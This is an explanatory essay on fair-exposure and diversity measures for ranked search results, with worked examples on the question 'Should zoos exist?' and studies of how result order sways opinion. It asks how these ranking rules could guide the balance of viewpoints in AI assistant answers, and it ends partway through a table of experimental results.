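# Fair exposure and diversity in ranked lists as a model for how AI assistants present contested viewpoints

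## Ranked lists, written answers and contested questions

Fair ranking is a branch of information retrieval, the computer science of search engines, that studies how ranked lists distribute readers' attention. Readers look mostly at the top of a list, so the order of the items largely determines which ones they see. Over the past decade, researchers have developed exact rules for dividing that attention among groups of items, such as male and female job applicants or web pages on opposite sides of a dispute. Related research on diversity provides methods for avoiding repetition in a list.

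Fair exposure and diversity measures were both developed for ranked lists, but an AI assistant answers in prose. If a user asks "Should zoos exist?", a search engine returns ten links, while an assistant returns a few paragraphs that give each side more or less room. The question is whether the rules for lists can specify how much room each side should get. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020) used the zoo question as the running example in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, which they believed was the first work to apply fair-ranking measures to viewpoints. It is a good example because most people can follow both sides without special knowledge.

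### From billions of pages to ten links

Before anyone searches, programs called crawlers collect web pages, and the search engine stores them in an index. When a query arrives, the engine retrieves a candidate set, which is the fixed collection of indexed pages it will choose from and order. *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Hager, 2026) describes the scale of this task as narrowing billions of documents to a page of typically ten. Other people wrote every page in the candidate set before the query arrived, and the ranking system can promote, demote or drop a page without changing its text.

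The engine orders the candidates by giving each a score. The systems of the 1960s and 1970s mainly looked for documents that contained the words of the query, according to the survey *Fairness in Search Systems* (Fang, Singh and Tao, 2024). Later systems weighted those words by rules of thumb. From the 2000s engineers used machine learning to find the best combination of signals from examples, and neural networks have since removed the need to design the signals by hand. The examples come from paid judges, who grade how well a page meets a query, often on a five-point scale, and from the clicks of ordinary users, which are cheaper to collect but harder to interpret.

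The score estimates relevance, the chance that an item is what the person asking wants. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), a relevance of 0.77 means that 77 per cent of the people who issue the query find the item relevant. Nobody observes this figure directly. *Probabilistic Retrieval*, a chapter of C. J. van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval*, explains that nothing can tell the system for certain which documents are relevant, so it has to estimate this from summary data.

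Relevance scores are easy to misread on a disputed question. A page defending zoos with a relevance of 0.80 satisfies four in five searchers, but that is not evidence that the page is right. If most people who look up zoos are fond of them, the page may score well for that reason alone.

### Position bias and its discount

Position bias is the tendency of readers to look at items near the top more than at items lower down. The classic evidence is the eye-tracking of students on Google in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* by Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), where the first two results drew most of the attention. To calculate with this tendency, researchers give each position a weight that stands for the attention it receives. The usual choice, which *RankSHAP* (2024) writes out in full, is

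weight = 1 / log₂(1 + position).

The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number. Each position's weight is 1/log₂(position + 1). For position 1, log₂ 2 = 1, so the weight is 1. For position 2, log₂ 3 = 1.58 and the weight is 0.63, and for position 3, log₂ 4 = 2 and the weight is 0.50. Positions 4, 5 and 6 get 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. The weights fall quickly at first and then more slowly, so the tenth result still has a weight of 0.29.

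Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance*, reasoned that readers are less likely to reach documents lower in a list, because reading takes time and effort and because they have already learned something from earlier documents. They chose a logarithmic discount because it grows with position but still gives lower documents some credit, since persistent readers may reach them. Dividing by the position itself, which would cut the tenth result to 0.10 of its value, seemed too steep to them. Their formula divides by the logarithm of the position, rather than of the position plus one, and doesn't discount position 1. At base 2, the first and second results therefore both count in full.

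The curve is a convention, as the difference between the two formulas shows. In the study by Joachims and colleagues, students viewed the first and second results almost equally often, which fits the older formula better at the top of the list. Draws and colleagues use the logarithm with the added one, and note that the right discount depends on how readers use the list. Any figure for a viewpoint's share of attention therefore depends on the choice of curve. A different curve might well be more accurate on a phone that shows three results at a time.

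### The probability ranking principle

Most search engines sort by relevance, highest first. Under certain assumptions, this order is provably the best, a result known as the probability ranking principle. *Probabilistic Retrieval* states that if a system ranks documents by decreasing probability of relevance, and estimates those probabilities as accurately as its data allow, it will be as effective overall for the user as those data permit.

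The reasoning is short. Let r be the relevance of the page at a given position and w the weight of that position. The usefulness of the whole list to the person searching is then the sum

U = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Suppose one page has relevance a and another has a lower relevance b, and the higher of two positions has weight w and the lower has a smaller weight v. Putting the more relevant page on top contributes wa + vb, while the reverse order contributes wb + va. The first sum is larger by (w − v)(a − b), which is positive because both factors are positive. Swapping the two pages therefore improves any list that places a less relevant page above a more relevant one, and only a list sorted by relevance has no such pair. This holds for any weights that decrease down the list.

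Suppose the candidate set for "Should zoos exist?" contains six pages, three in favour of zoos and three against, with relevance scores from Singh and Joachims's example about job applicants.

| Position | Page | Relevance | Weight | Relevance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | supports zoos | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | supports zoos | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.498 |
| 3 | supports zoos | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.390 |
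| 4 | opposes zoos | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.332 |
| 5 | opposes zoos | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.294 |
| 6 | opposes zoos | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.267 |

The last column adds up to 2.581, and no other order of these six pages reaches that total. But swapping the third and fourth pages lowers usefulness by only 0.01 × 0.07, or 0.0007, which no searcher would notice. Sorting by relevance still puts every supporting page above every opposing one. Cases like this led researchers to write rules for exposure, the attention an item can expect from the positions it occupies.

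The proof also assumes that the value of each page is independent of the others on the list, which fits disputed questions badly. Robertson (1977), who set out the justification in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, conceded that the principle fails when this assumption does not hold, and attributed the failure to considering documents one at a time. A reader who has just finished two pages on how zoos breed endangered species will get little from a third, but will now get more from a page on what confinement does to elephants. In the sum above, the third breeding page still counts for its full 0.78. Methods for diversity start from this defect. *Introductory review to quantum information retrieval* (2020) identifies a further assumption, that people go through the results in order, and notes that real users skip.

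Even where the assumptions hold, U measures only the searcher's gain. Singh and Joachims object that a ranking system also has responsibilities to those it ranks, since a writer's chance of finding readers depends on position. For the zoo question, one might add the public, which has some interest in whether its members hear more than one side. The proof neither supports nor undermines that claim, which isn't mathematical.

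### Contested questions, viewpoints and stance labels

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and no single answer is widely accepted. Many heated disputes don't meet this definition. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022) covers only topics it considers open to real debate, such as abortion and illegal immigration. It excludes topics that suffer from false balance, where the media present two sides as more equal than the evidence warrants. Whether human emissions warm the climate is a question of this excluded kind. "Should zoos exist?" is contested because the answer depends on how one weighs conservation and education against the lives of captive animals. It has factual parts, such as how many species captive breeding has saved from extinction, but people who agree on that number may still disagree about zoos.

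A viewpoint is a position on such a question, either for or against, or one of several distinct answers (close all zoos, keep only those that breed endangered species, leave things as they are). A stance label identifies the viewpoint a text supports. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* uses four labels (pro, neutral, against and not relevant). Draws and colleagues use a seven-point scale from −3 (strongly opposing) to +3 (strongly supporting). A call to close all zoos at once gets −3, an argument against zoos that acknowledges their benefits gets −1, and "I'm in favor of zoos, let's keep them" gets +2.

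The measured diversity of a ranked list depends on how its pages are labeled. On the seven-point scale, zero covers pages with no opinion, pages that present both sides evenly, and irrelevant pages. A count of opposing pages therefore leaves out a balanced overview at the top of the results, even though it may do more for the opposing side than an angry editorial at position nine. The scale also omits reasons, so a writer who opposes zoos because animals suffer in them can get the same −2 as one who opposes them because they cost the city too much. *How Different, or Different How?* (2026), on systems that show people views other than their own, treats the form of the label as a design choice: a system that records stances on several separate concepts can act on differences that a single scale conceals.

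People can label a few hundred pages themselves, but a search engine that meets new disputes every day needs a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) describes its classifier as comparable to the state of the art and reports a macro F1 of 0.72. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average across all categories, and a perfect score is 1. Newer language models may well do better, but any remaining errors will affect calculations of how much attention each side receives.

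### One text instead of ten links

An AI assistant can answer the zoo question in two ways. The first is to rely on its training alone. A language model has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text, and it uses them to compose an answer piece by piece. It selects no documents when it answers, so there is no candidate set like a search engine's, and nobody can check which documents it passed over.

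The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first fetches documents and then has a language model write an answer from them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, work this way. According to a Google engineer's account in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, the AI feature runs on top of the older retrieval and ranking system. Search Engine Journal describes a step that Google calls query fan-out, in which the system splits a complex query into several smaller ones, retrieves results for each, and merges them into one response. For a question about zoos, the smaller queries might concern breeding programmes, animal welfare and school visits. A different split would bring in different pages, and perhaps a different balance of sides, before the model started writing.

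RAG therefore still uses a candidate set and a ranking, but either may differ from those behind the ordinary list of links. In June 2026 Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of a control that lets sites withdraw from AI answers without affecting their place in ordinary search. If animal-welfare charities used it more than zoos did, the written answer would draw on a set of pages more favourable to zoos than the list below it.

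Fewer people may reach that list. In August 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* reported a test in which a fuller AI answer opens by default for some queries and pushes the ten links far down the page. According to eWeek's *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It*, a list let readers see competing sources and judge for themselves, while a single response compresses both the information and the uncertainty. But someone who opens only the top link may well read just one side of the argument, and a decent summary could have given them both.

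In either case the reader now has a text, which might mention breeding programmes in the first sentence, give confinement a longer paragraph, combine two sources in one clause and end with a verdict. A fair-ranking rule needs a fixed set of items, a label and a relevance score for each item, and a known weight for each position. The question is which parts of such a rule still apply to a text like this one, and which lose their meaning without a list.

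### Measuring a share and deciding what is due

Nearly every complaint that a search engine or an assistant is biased mixes two problems, measuring how much attention each viewpoint gets and deciding how much it ought to get. Fang and colleagues use "bias" for an observable feature of a system, with no verdict implied, and "fairness" for an ethical judgement. Their example is a restaurant search that favours places near the user, which is biased but which hardly anyone would call unfair.

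The six zoo pages illustrate the difference between measuring exposure and deciding what share is fair. The opposing pages hold positions 4 to 6, which carry 36 per cent of the total weight. Anyone who accepts the labels and the discount must accept that figure, but whether it is too low depends on the standard of fairness. Someone who thinks that two sides deserve equal time would want 50 per cent. Someone who would rather follow public opinion needs a poll, and might conclude that 36 per cent is generous. A third person might want the share to reflect what specialists in conservation and animal welfare think, and would first have to decide who counts as a specialist. Better eye-tracking or a better classifier would make the 36 per cent figure more accurate but would not resolve the disagreement between these three people.

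Researchers in fair ranking mostly acknowledge that they have to choose a definition of fairness. Singh and Joachims conjecture that no single definition of a fair ranking exists and that the right one depends on the application, and the user of their method supplies the definition. Draws and colleagues likewise choose a definition before they measure anything. They compare the mix of viewpoints near the top of a list with the mix in the whole list, so if nine of every ten pages in the list support zoos, a ranking that keeps that ratio all the way down counts as fair.

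## Exposure and the rules for sharing it

Singh and Joachims offer a method for finding the most useful ranking that satisfies a given definition of fairness. The method produces a set of lists, each with a probability, and the search engine uses those probabilities to draw one list each time somebody sends the query. The example of the six zoo pages shows why a draw is necessary.

### Why a single list falls short

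A stands for a page that supports zoos and B for one that opposes them. A side's average exposure is the sum of the weights of its positions, divided by its number of pages. Sorting by relevance gives the order AAABBB. The supporting pages then average (1 + 0.631 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.710, and the opposing pages (0.431 + 0.387 + 0.356) / 3 = 0.391. The expected attention for an opposing page is 45 per cent lower than for a supporting one, although the two sides differ by only 0.03 in average relevance.

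| What readers get | Average exposure of A | Average exposure of B | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAABBB | 0.710 | 0.391 | 2.581 |
| ABABAB | 0.629 | 0.473 | 2.577 |
| ABBBAA | 0.581 | 0.521 | 2.572 |
| ABABAB or BABABA, by coin toss | 0.551 | 0.551 | 2.570 |

Alternating the sides still leaves the opposing pages with 25 per cent less exposure, because A comes first in every pair. The most even fixed order puts A in the first position and the last two. A still gets more exposure, since the weights of those three positions add up to 1.743, more than half of the total of 3.305. Whichever side comes first gets more exposure, so no fixed order of these six pages can give both sides the same average.

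A coin toss can give both sides equal exposure. Half the readers get ABABAB and half get BABABA, so each side averages (0.629 + 0.473) / 2 = 0.551. This lowers usefulness by 0.4 per cent compared with the relevance order. The equality holds for any set of position weights, because each side occupies every position half the time. That is an advantage, since nobody knows the true weights exactly. The near-balance of ABBBAA depends on the logarithmic curve. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) uses a steeper curve, in which each position has half the weight of the one above. On that curve, the gap between the sides in ABBBAA grows from 10 to 20 per cent.

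Longer lists need less randomness. When Singh and Joachims applied the same rule to 25 news articles, 15 from one source and 10 from another, the best solution was almost a fixed list, with randomness only in the first few positions.

### The matrix and the linear program

Singh and Joachims call a collection of lists with probabilities a probabilistic ranking. They summarise it in a matrix P with a row for each page and a column for each position, where the entry Pᵢⱼ is the probability that page i appears at position j. Each row adds up to 1, because every page has to appear somewhere, and each column adds up to 1, because every position holds one page. Mathematicians call such a matrix doubly stochastic. For the coin toss it looks like this:

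| Page | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| B1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The exposure of a page is the average of the position weights, each counted with the probability that the page lands there. With vⱼ for the weight of position j,

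Exposure(i) = Pᵢ₁v₁ + Pᵢ₂v₂ + … + Pᵢₙvₙ.

Page A1 gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.631 = 0.815. Page A3 gets only 0.372, though its relevance is just 0.02 lower. Singh and Joachims point out that a rule for groups does not address differences within a group. On the zoo question, many more people will see the argument in the best-placed opposing page than the arguments in the other two.

The usefulness of the whole arrangement is each page's exposure times its relevance, added up over the pages. In matrix notation, with u for the column of relevance scores and v for the column of position weights, this is uᵀPv. The task is then to

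maximise uᵀPv,

subject to every row and every column of P adding up to 1, every entry lying between 0 and 1, and a fairness condition of the form fᵀPv = 0.

The column f encodes the fairness rule as one number for each page. For equal average exposure on the zoo question, f is +1/3 for each supporting page and −1/3 for each opposing one, so fᵀPv is the difference between the two groups' average exposures.

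This is a linear program, meaning that the goal and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software finds the optimum quickly. Searching through every possible order would be impractical for long rankings, since six pages have 720 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. The matrix has only 36 unknowns for six pages and 100 for ten. Without the fairness condition, the program returns the relevance order.

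A search engine cannot display a matrix of probabilities, so the last step turns P back into lists. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that this is possible. One procedure finds a list that puts every page at a position where its probability is above zero, gives that list a share equal to the smallest of those probabilities, subtracts the share from each of them, and repeats until the matrix is all zeros. In the coin-toss matrix, the procedure can give ABABAB a share of one half, which leaves BABABA with the other half. For N pages, (N − 1)² + 1 lists are always enough, which is 26 for six pages. The engine then picks one list at random, using the shares as probabilities.

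However, different sets of lists can produce the same matrix. A coin toss between ABBABA and BAABAB produces the matrix above, with the same exposure for every page and the same expected usefulness, but each of these lists is more even than strict alternation. The side that comes first averages an exposure of 0.596 and the other 0.506, which is 15 per cent less. In ABABAB, the difference is 25 per cent. The linear program cannot distinguish the two solutions because it works only with P.

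### Three rules and their cost

Singh and Joachims work out three fairness conditions. Equal average exposure, which they call demographic parity, is the simplest:

Exposure(A) = Exposure(B),

where each term is the average over the pages of that group. It takes no account of relevance. Exposure proportional to relevance, their disparate treatment constraint, divides each side by the group's average relevance:

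Exposure(A) / Relevance(A) = Exposure(B) / Relevance(B).

Their disparate impact constraint concerns clicks. In their simple model, the chance that someone clicks on a page is the chance that they look at it times the chance that they find it relevant. The condition makes each group's average click rate proportional to its average relevance:

Clicks(A) / Relevance(A) = Clicks(B) / Relevance(B).

All three fit the same linear program and differ only in f.

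Singh and Joachims test them on six job applicants, three men followed by three women. Their paper gives the relevances as 0.81 down to 0.76, but its published results can be reproduced only with 0.82 down to 0.77, the values that Fang and colleagues print for the same example. Singh and Joachims also use natural logarithms, which multiply every weight by 1.44 and leave all comparisons unchanged. Sorting by relevance gives a usefulness of 3.8193. Equal average exposure lowers it to 3.8031, a loss of 0.4 per cent. Exposure proportional to relevance lowers it slightly less, to 3.8044 when calculated from the same relevances.

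Singh and Joachims measure how far a ranking departs from proportionality by dividing one side of the condition by the other. A result of 1 means both groups get the same exposure per unit of relevance. Ranking by relevance gives a ratio of 1.7483, so the men get about 75 per cent more exposure than the women per unit of relevance. On the zoo pages, choosing the order with a weighted coin that picks ABABAB 57 per cent of the time brings the ratio to 1, with average exposures of 0.561 for the supporters and 0.540 for the opponents.

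In this example, the condition on clicks gives the same result as equal average exposure, 3.8031 to four decimals, even though it looks like the strictest use of relevance. This happens because relevance largely cancels out. If all the pages on one side are equally relevant, that side's click rate is its exposure times its relevance, and dividing by relevance leaves only the exposure. For single items, relevance cancels completely. Singh and Joachims doubt that the rule makes sense for individuals, since it would amount to ordering them at random.

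These losses are small because the two groups are almost equally relevant. Singh and Joachims also consider relevances of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 for one group and 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 for the other. Equal average exposure yields the same lottery as before, but every second result is now nearly useless, and usefulness drops by about 21 per cent. No lottery can make exposure proportional to relevance in this case, because the first group is about 40 times as relevant and even the order AAABBB gives it only 1.82 times the exposure. Proportional exposure would also be impossible if supporting pages averaged 0.80 and opposing pages 0.40, since the required ratio of 2 still exceeds 1.82. Singh and Joachims suggest adding documents that belong to neither group, and here two neutral pages between the sides would raise the highest attainable ratio to 2.12.

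The word "average" also matters when one side has more pages. Suppose the candidate set has eight pages for zoos and two against. Equal average exposure gives the opposing side 20 per cent of the total attention. Equal time for the two sides requires comparing totals instead, which is how Fang and colleagues write the rule. But even if the two opposing pages held the top two positions in every list, they would get only 36 per cent, so equal totals would require adding opposing pages or dropping supporting ones.

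### Why exposure should follow relevance

One of the inventors of the proportional rule later criticised it. In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) object that nobody has justified making exposure proportional to relevance rather than, say, to its square. The choice hardly matters for the zoo pages, because the two sides have nearly equal average relevance. If the averages were 0.80 and 0.40, however, the proportional rule would give an exposure ratio of 2 to 1, and the squared rule 4 to 1.

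Saito and Joachims also show that giving items exposure in proportion to their relevance can leave an item worse off than a random order would. In their example there are two users and two items, and only the top position gets any attention. The first item has relevance 0.8 for one user and 0.5 for the other, and the second item has 0.3 and 0.4, so exposure is divided in the ratio 1.3 to 0.7. The most useful way to do this always shows the first item to the first user, and gives the second item the top place for the second user 70 per cent of the time. The second item's exposure, weighted by relevance, is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, compared with 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35 under a random order. They propose that no item should do worse than under a random order, and that no item should be one that would do better with another item's positions than with its own.

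Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, give an example with political viewpoints. A news site ranks ten right-leaning and ten left-leaning articles for readers, 51 per cent of whom want only the right-leaning articles and 49 per cent only the left-leaning ones. Sorting by relevance puts every left-leaning article in positions 11 to 20. On the logarithmic curve, these articles get 35 per cent of the exposure. The proportional rule would give them 49 per cent and reduce usefulness by about half a per cent.

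In this example, relevance is the share of readers who agree with an article, so the proportional rule reproduces the political make-up of the site's audience. It doesn't establish whether a viewpoint deserves that share. The relevance scores may also be wrong. Morik and colleagues describe a site that ranks articles by how often people have read them. An article that attracts an early reader by chance moves up, where more people see it, and its count grows further. Exposure proportional to that count would give an article more exposure because it had already had some.

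### Fairness that accumulates

While Singh and Joachims were working on groups, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) addressed the same problem for individual items in *Equity of Attention*. They observed that attention falls steeply down a list, while relevance often barely falls. In the order AAABBB, the top zoo page has 17 per cent of the total relevance but gets 30 per cent of the attention. No single list can correct this, so Biega and colleagues require each item's accumulated attention to be proportional to its accumulated relevance over a series of lists. They call this amortised fairness, after the practice of paying off a debt in instalments.

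They measure unfairness by scaling attention and relevance to the same total, taking the difference between the two for each item, ignoring the sign, and adding up the differences:

unfairness = |attention₁ − relevance₁| + |attention₂ − relevance₂| + …

This comes to 0.30 for one showing of AAABBB and grows by 0.30 each time the engine shows the same list again. Their method keeps a running account for every item and, at each new query, moves up those that have received less attention than they are due. A quality floor between 0 and 1 limits this reordering. It is the minimum fraction of the original list's usefulness that each new list must keep. At 1 the method can only reorder ties, and at 0 it can use any order.

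Biega and colleagues ranked Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong 20,000 times. When the listings were ordered by relevance, unfairness grew linearly. Without a quality floor, their method repeatedly made up for the attention listings had missed, so unfairness did not keep growing. But on artificial data in which relevance fell exponentially down the list and only the top position got attention, a floor of 0.5 or higher prevented any such correction and left the items in relevance order.

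For some lists, Biega and colleagues ignore relevance and prefer equal attention. Their examples include rankings that may be biased but can't be confidently corrected, and lists that don't answer a query, such as the candidates on an election information site. A disputed question is somewhat like both, because people may well suspect the relevance scores of bias, and many would object if the more popular answer always came first.

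When a running account covers different queries, its totals can balance even if an anti-zoo page loses attention on "Should zoos exist?" and regains it on a search for zoo opening times, where few people want it. Diaz and colleagues avoid this by measuring exposure separately for each information need. Under their principle of equal expected exposure, items of the same relevance grade should get the same average exposure over repeated answers to one query. The ideal system keeps higher grades above lower ones and shuffles the items within each grade. If all six zoo pages had the same grade, it would choose each of the 720 possible orders with equal probability, and each page would get an average exposure of 0.551.

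The result then depends heavily on the grades. If the judges grade the three opposing pages one level lower, the ideal system always ranks the supporting pages first, and average exposure returns to 0.710 for the supporting pages and 0.391 for the opposing ones. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that their target under-exposes a group whose documents tend to get lower grades, and suggest a different target for such cases.

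Diaz and colleagues score a system by the squared distance between the exposure it gives and the exposure it should give. One part of this score measures how unequally the system spreads exposure, and the other measures how much exposure falls on relevant items. A fixed list with every relevant item at the top does very well on relevance but badly on equality, while a complete shuffle of the whole collection does the reverse. To move between these extremes, they draw lists one position at a time. A page's chance of coming first is proportional to its score, and the system then removes the page it drew and draws again for the next position. With the zoo scores, a supporting page comes first 51 per cent of the time. Raising all scores to a higher power before the draw brings the lists closer to the relevance order.

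Later work still uses these ideas. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a shared evaluation in which research teams had to submit many rankings for each query so that the organisers could measure expected exposure. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) defines exposure as the expected weight of a document's position. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) calls fairness of exposure the most common fairness objective in ranking.

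### What one reader is guaranteed

The two equal exposures of 0.551 are averages over many readers. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) describes expected exposure as what each item obtains once users have seen enough rankings. Someone who asks the zoo question once sees only one list, and equal averages don't guarantee that any particular list is balanced.

A coin toss between AAABBB and BBBAAA also gives each side an average exposure of 0.551, so it satisfies equal average exposure even though every reader gets a list in which one side has 45 per cent less exposure than the other. The linear program rejects this toss only because its usefulness is 2.567, slightly below the 2.570 of the alternating lists. If the relevance scores were all equal, both options would be equally useful and the program could return either.

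Asking again may not help either. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the draw to the user's identity, so that a person who repeats a query gets the same list. This makes search less confusing, but a reader who drew AAABBB will see the supporting pages first every time.

Personalised results can also hide one-sided lists behind a fair total. An engine could show supporting pages to people who like zoos and opposing pages to people who don't, and both sides would get equal exposure overall. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses separate measures to compare the exposure of a group of items with its target for each user, for each group of users, and for all users together. Only a measure for each user would be certain to detect this kind of sorting.

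A measure built for many lists can mislead when it is used to score only one. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) includes a proof that the amortised-attention measure, when applied to one user's list, gives its best score to plain relevance order, which is the order Biega and colleagues set out to correct.

A system that picks a list at random can protect each individual reader by drawing only from lists that are acceptable on their own. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2022) draws only from lists that keep each group's number of top places within set limits. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) combines such limits with guarantees for individual items. According to the 2023 paper, when a ranking meets a group's target only on average, the group's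 count in the top k places typically misses the target by about √k, or roughly three places in a top ten.

For the zoo pages, one such limit would require each pair of positions (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6) to contain one page from each side. Eight patterns meet this limit, including ABABAB and ABBABA, but AAABBB does not. The largest gap any reader can meet is then 25 per cent. For two groups and this kind of limit, the 2023 method keeps at least 81 per cent of the usefulness of the best solution that meets the same conditions. In experiments, it lost at most 6 per cent compared with methods without the guarantee. The loss of usefulness is therefore acceptable, but the protection comes from the limit on each list, not from equal expected exposure.

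### Claims of items and service to readers

Fair exposure has this gap because its purpose is to protect the items. A job applicant appears in lists shown to many employers, so a high place in one can make up for a low place in another, and her average exposure is what matters to her. But someone reading about a disputed question sees only one or a few lists. Diversity methods are designed to serve the reader. Singh and Joachims explain that diversification changes the measure of usefulness to the user, for example by giving less credit to a second page that repeats the first. Their method keeps that measure unchanged and adds rights for the items.

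Castillo, in *Fairness and Transparency in Ranking*, makes the same distinction and adds that diversity is symmetric. Too many pages of any one kind count as the same defect, whereas fairness is concerned with particular groups at risk of exclusion. Suppose the three opposing pages among the six zoo pages are reprints of one article by an animal charity. A diversity method would keep one and push the others down, because a reader learns nothing new from them. A rule of equal average exposure would still count all three and give them half the total attention.

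The two aims overlap in practice. A common family of diversity scores measures how well a list serves people interested in each aspect of a topic, then averages over the aspects. Diaz and colleagues find that, under suitable assumptions, such a score equals the relevance part of their own measure for groups, but leaves out the part that penalises unequal exposure.

Job applicants clearly hold the claim to exposure when they are ranked, but it is much less clear who holds it when viewpoints are ranked, since a view such as opposition to zoos has no livelihood at stake. If the claim belongs to the writers, whose access to willing listeners Singh and Joachims treat as a matter of free speech, a lottery can satisfy it. But most complaints about one-sided answers are made on behalf of readers, who may vote or form a lasting opinion after a single search. If the claim is theirs, balance averaged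 over other people's lists does little for them, and the list they see has to be balanced.

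## Whether order and share change what readers believe

A balanced list matters to readers only if an unbalanced one would leave them with a different opinion. A list could change opinions through share, the proportion of what someone reads that supports each viewpoint, or through order, if the first argument someone reads influences them more than the fifth. A person who reads all six zoo pages from top to bottom gets an equal share of both sides, so only order could sway them. If only share matters, position weights are just a forecast of which pages people will read. If order matters too, the early pages need extra weight even for readers who finish the list.

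### The search engine manipulation effect

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Robert Epstein, who reported with Robertson in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015) that biased rankings can shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. Their five randomised experiments had 4,556 participants in the United States and India, according to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), a later paper from Epstein's group.

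Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated one of these experiments using the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. The 1,200 participants, most of them Americans, read short neutral biographies of both men and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine with 30 real web pages, listed six to a screen, before choosing again. One group saw the 15 pages favouring Cameron first, a second saw the 15 favouring Miliband first, and a third saw the two kinds alternate. In the two groups with biased rankings, the number of people who chose the favoured candidate rose by 39.0 per cent, close to the 37.1 per cent in the original experiment.

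Epstein's measure divides the increase in a candidate's supporters by the number of people who already preferred that candidate, so it gives a larger figure than the change in vote share. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, report an experiment on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. Of 246 people who saw biased rankings, 124 chose the favoured view before searching and 155 afterwards. That is a rise of 25.0 per cent on Epstein's measure, but support among all 246 rose from 50 to 63 per cent. The same paper reports rises of 30.9 per cent on fracking and 17.8 per cent on whether people are born gay or choose to be. The data date from 2016, and the researchers included only people without strong beliefs on the topic.

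The effect was smaller among voters judging their own politicians. NDTV's *Election based search rankings are very influential, need regulation* describes the Indian experiment, in which more than 2,000 undecided voters searched for information on three candidates for prime minister. The rankings shifted about 12 per cent of votes. These voters probably knew the candidates already, whereas participants in the 2017 study rated their familiarity with Miliband at 2.8 out of 10.

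Epstein and colleagues also tried to suppress the effect. A banner warning that the ranking favoured one candidate cut the shift from 39.0 to 22.1 per cent, and adding a label to every result cut it to 13.8. Only alternating the results removed the effect. Without a warning, about 8 per cent of participants showed that they had noticed the bias, and these participants moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others. Epstein and Li suggest that people may have too much faith in what computers produce.

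Epstein and colleagues attribute the shift largely to order. Their design can't establish this, because changing the order also changed what people read. Clicks fell steeply with rank, and in the biased groups the first two screens contained nothing that favoured the other candidate. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a 2022 experiment with the same kind of search engine, people who saw a plain biased ranking opened 4.25 results on average, and anyone who opened the top four read only one side's case.

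### Separating order from share

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of order alone. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. Each of the 364 participants had a mild opinion on the assigned topic and spent at least two minutes on a list of ten search results, always five on each side. The order ranged from a nearly even mixture to all five results for one side above all five for the other. Of the five topics, 209 participants got the question of whether obesity is a disease, and only nine got the zoo question.

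Afterwards, 70 per cent of participants had shifted by at least one point on a seven-point scale. The average size of the shift did not differ detectably between the orders, and the data were 8.6 times as likely if order had no effect as if it had one. Participants did not perceive the extreme list as less diverse than the mixed one.

However, this test departed from the preregistered plan by measuring how far people's opinions moved but not in which direction. It could therefore miss a bias that sent more people towards the side on top without changing how far they moved. Draws and colleagues examined direction in a separate, exploratory analysis. The table below compares their results with the share of exposure that the logarithmic weights assign to the favoured side. The last column gives the difference in average opinion change, in points on the seven-point scale, between people whose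 list favoured the supporting side and those whose list favoured the opposing side.

| Order of the ten results | Favoured side's share of exposure | Favoured side's share of opened results | Difference in opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little bias | 54% | 52% | 0.02 |
| Moderate bias | 58% | 61% | 0.17 |
| Extreme bias | 65% | 71% | 0.67 |

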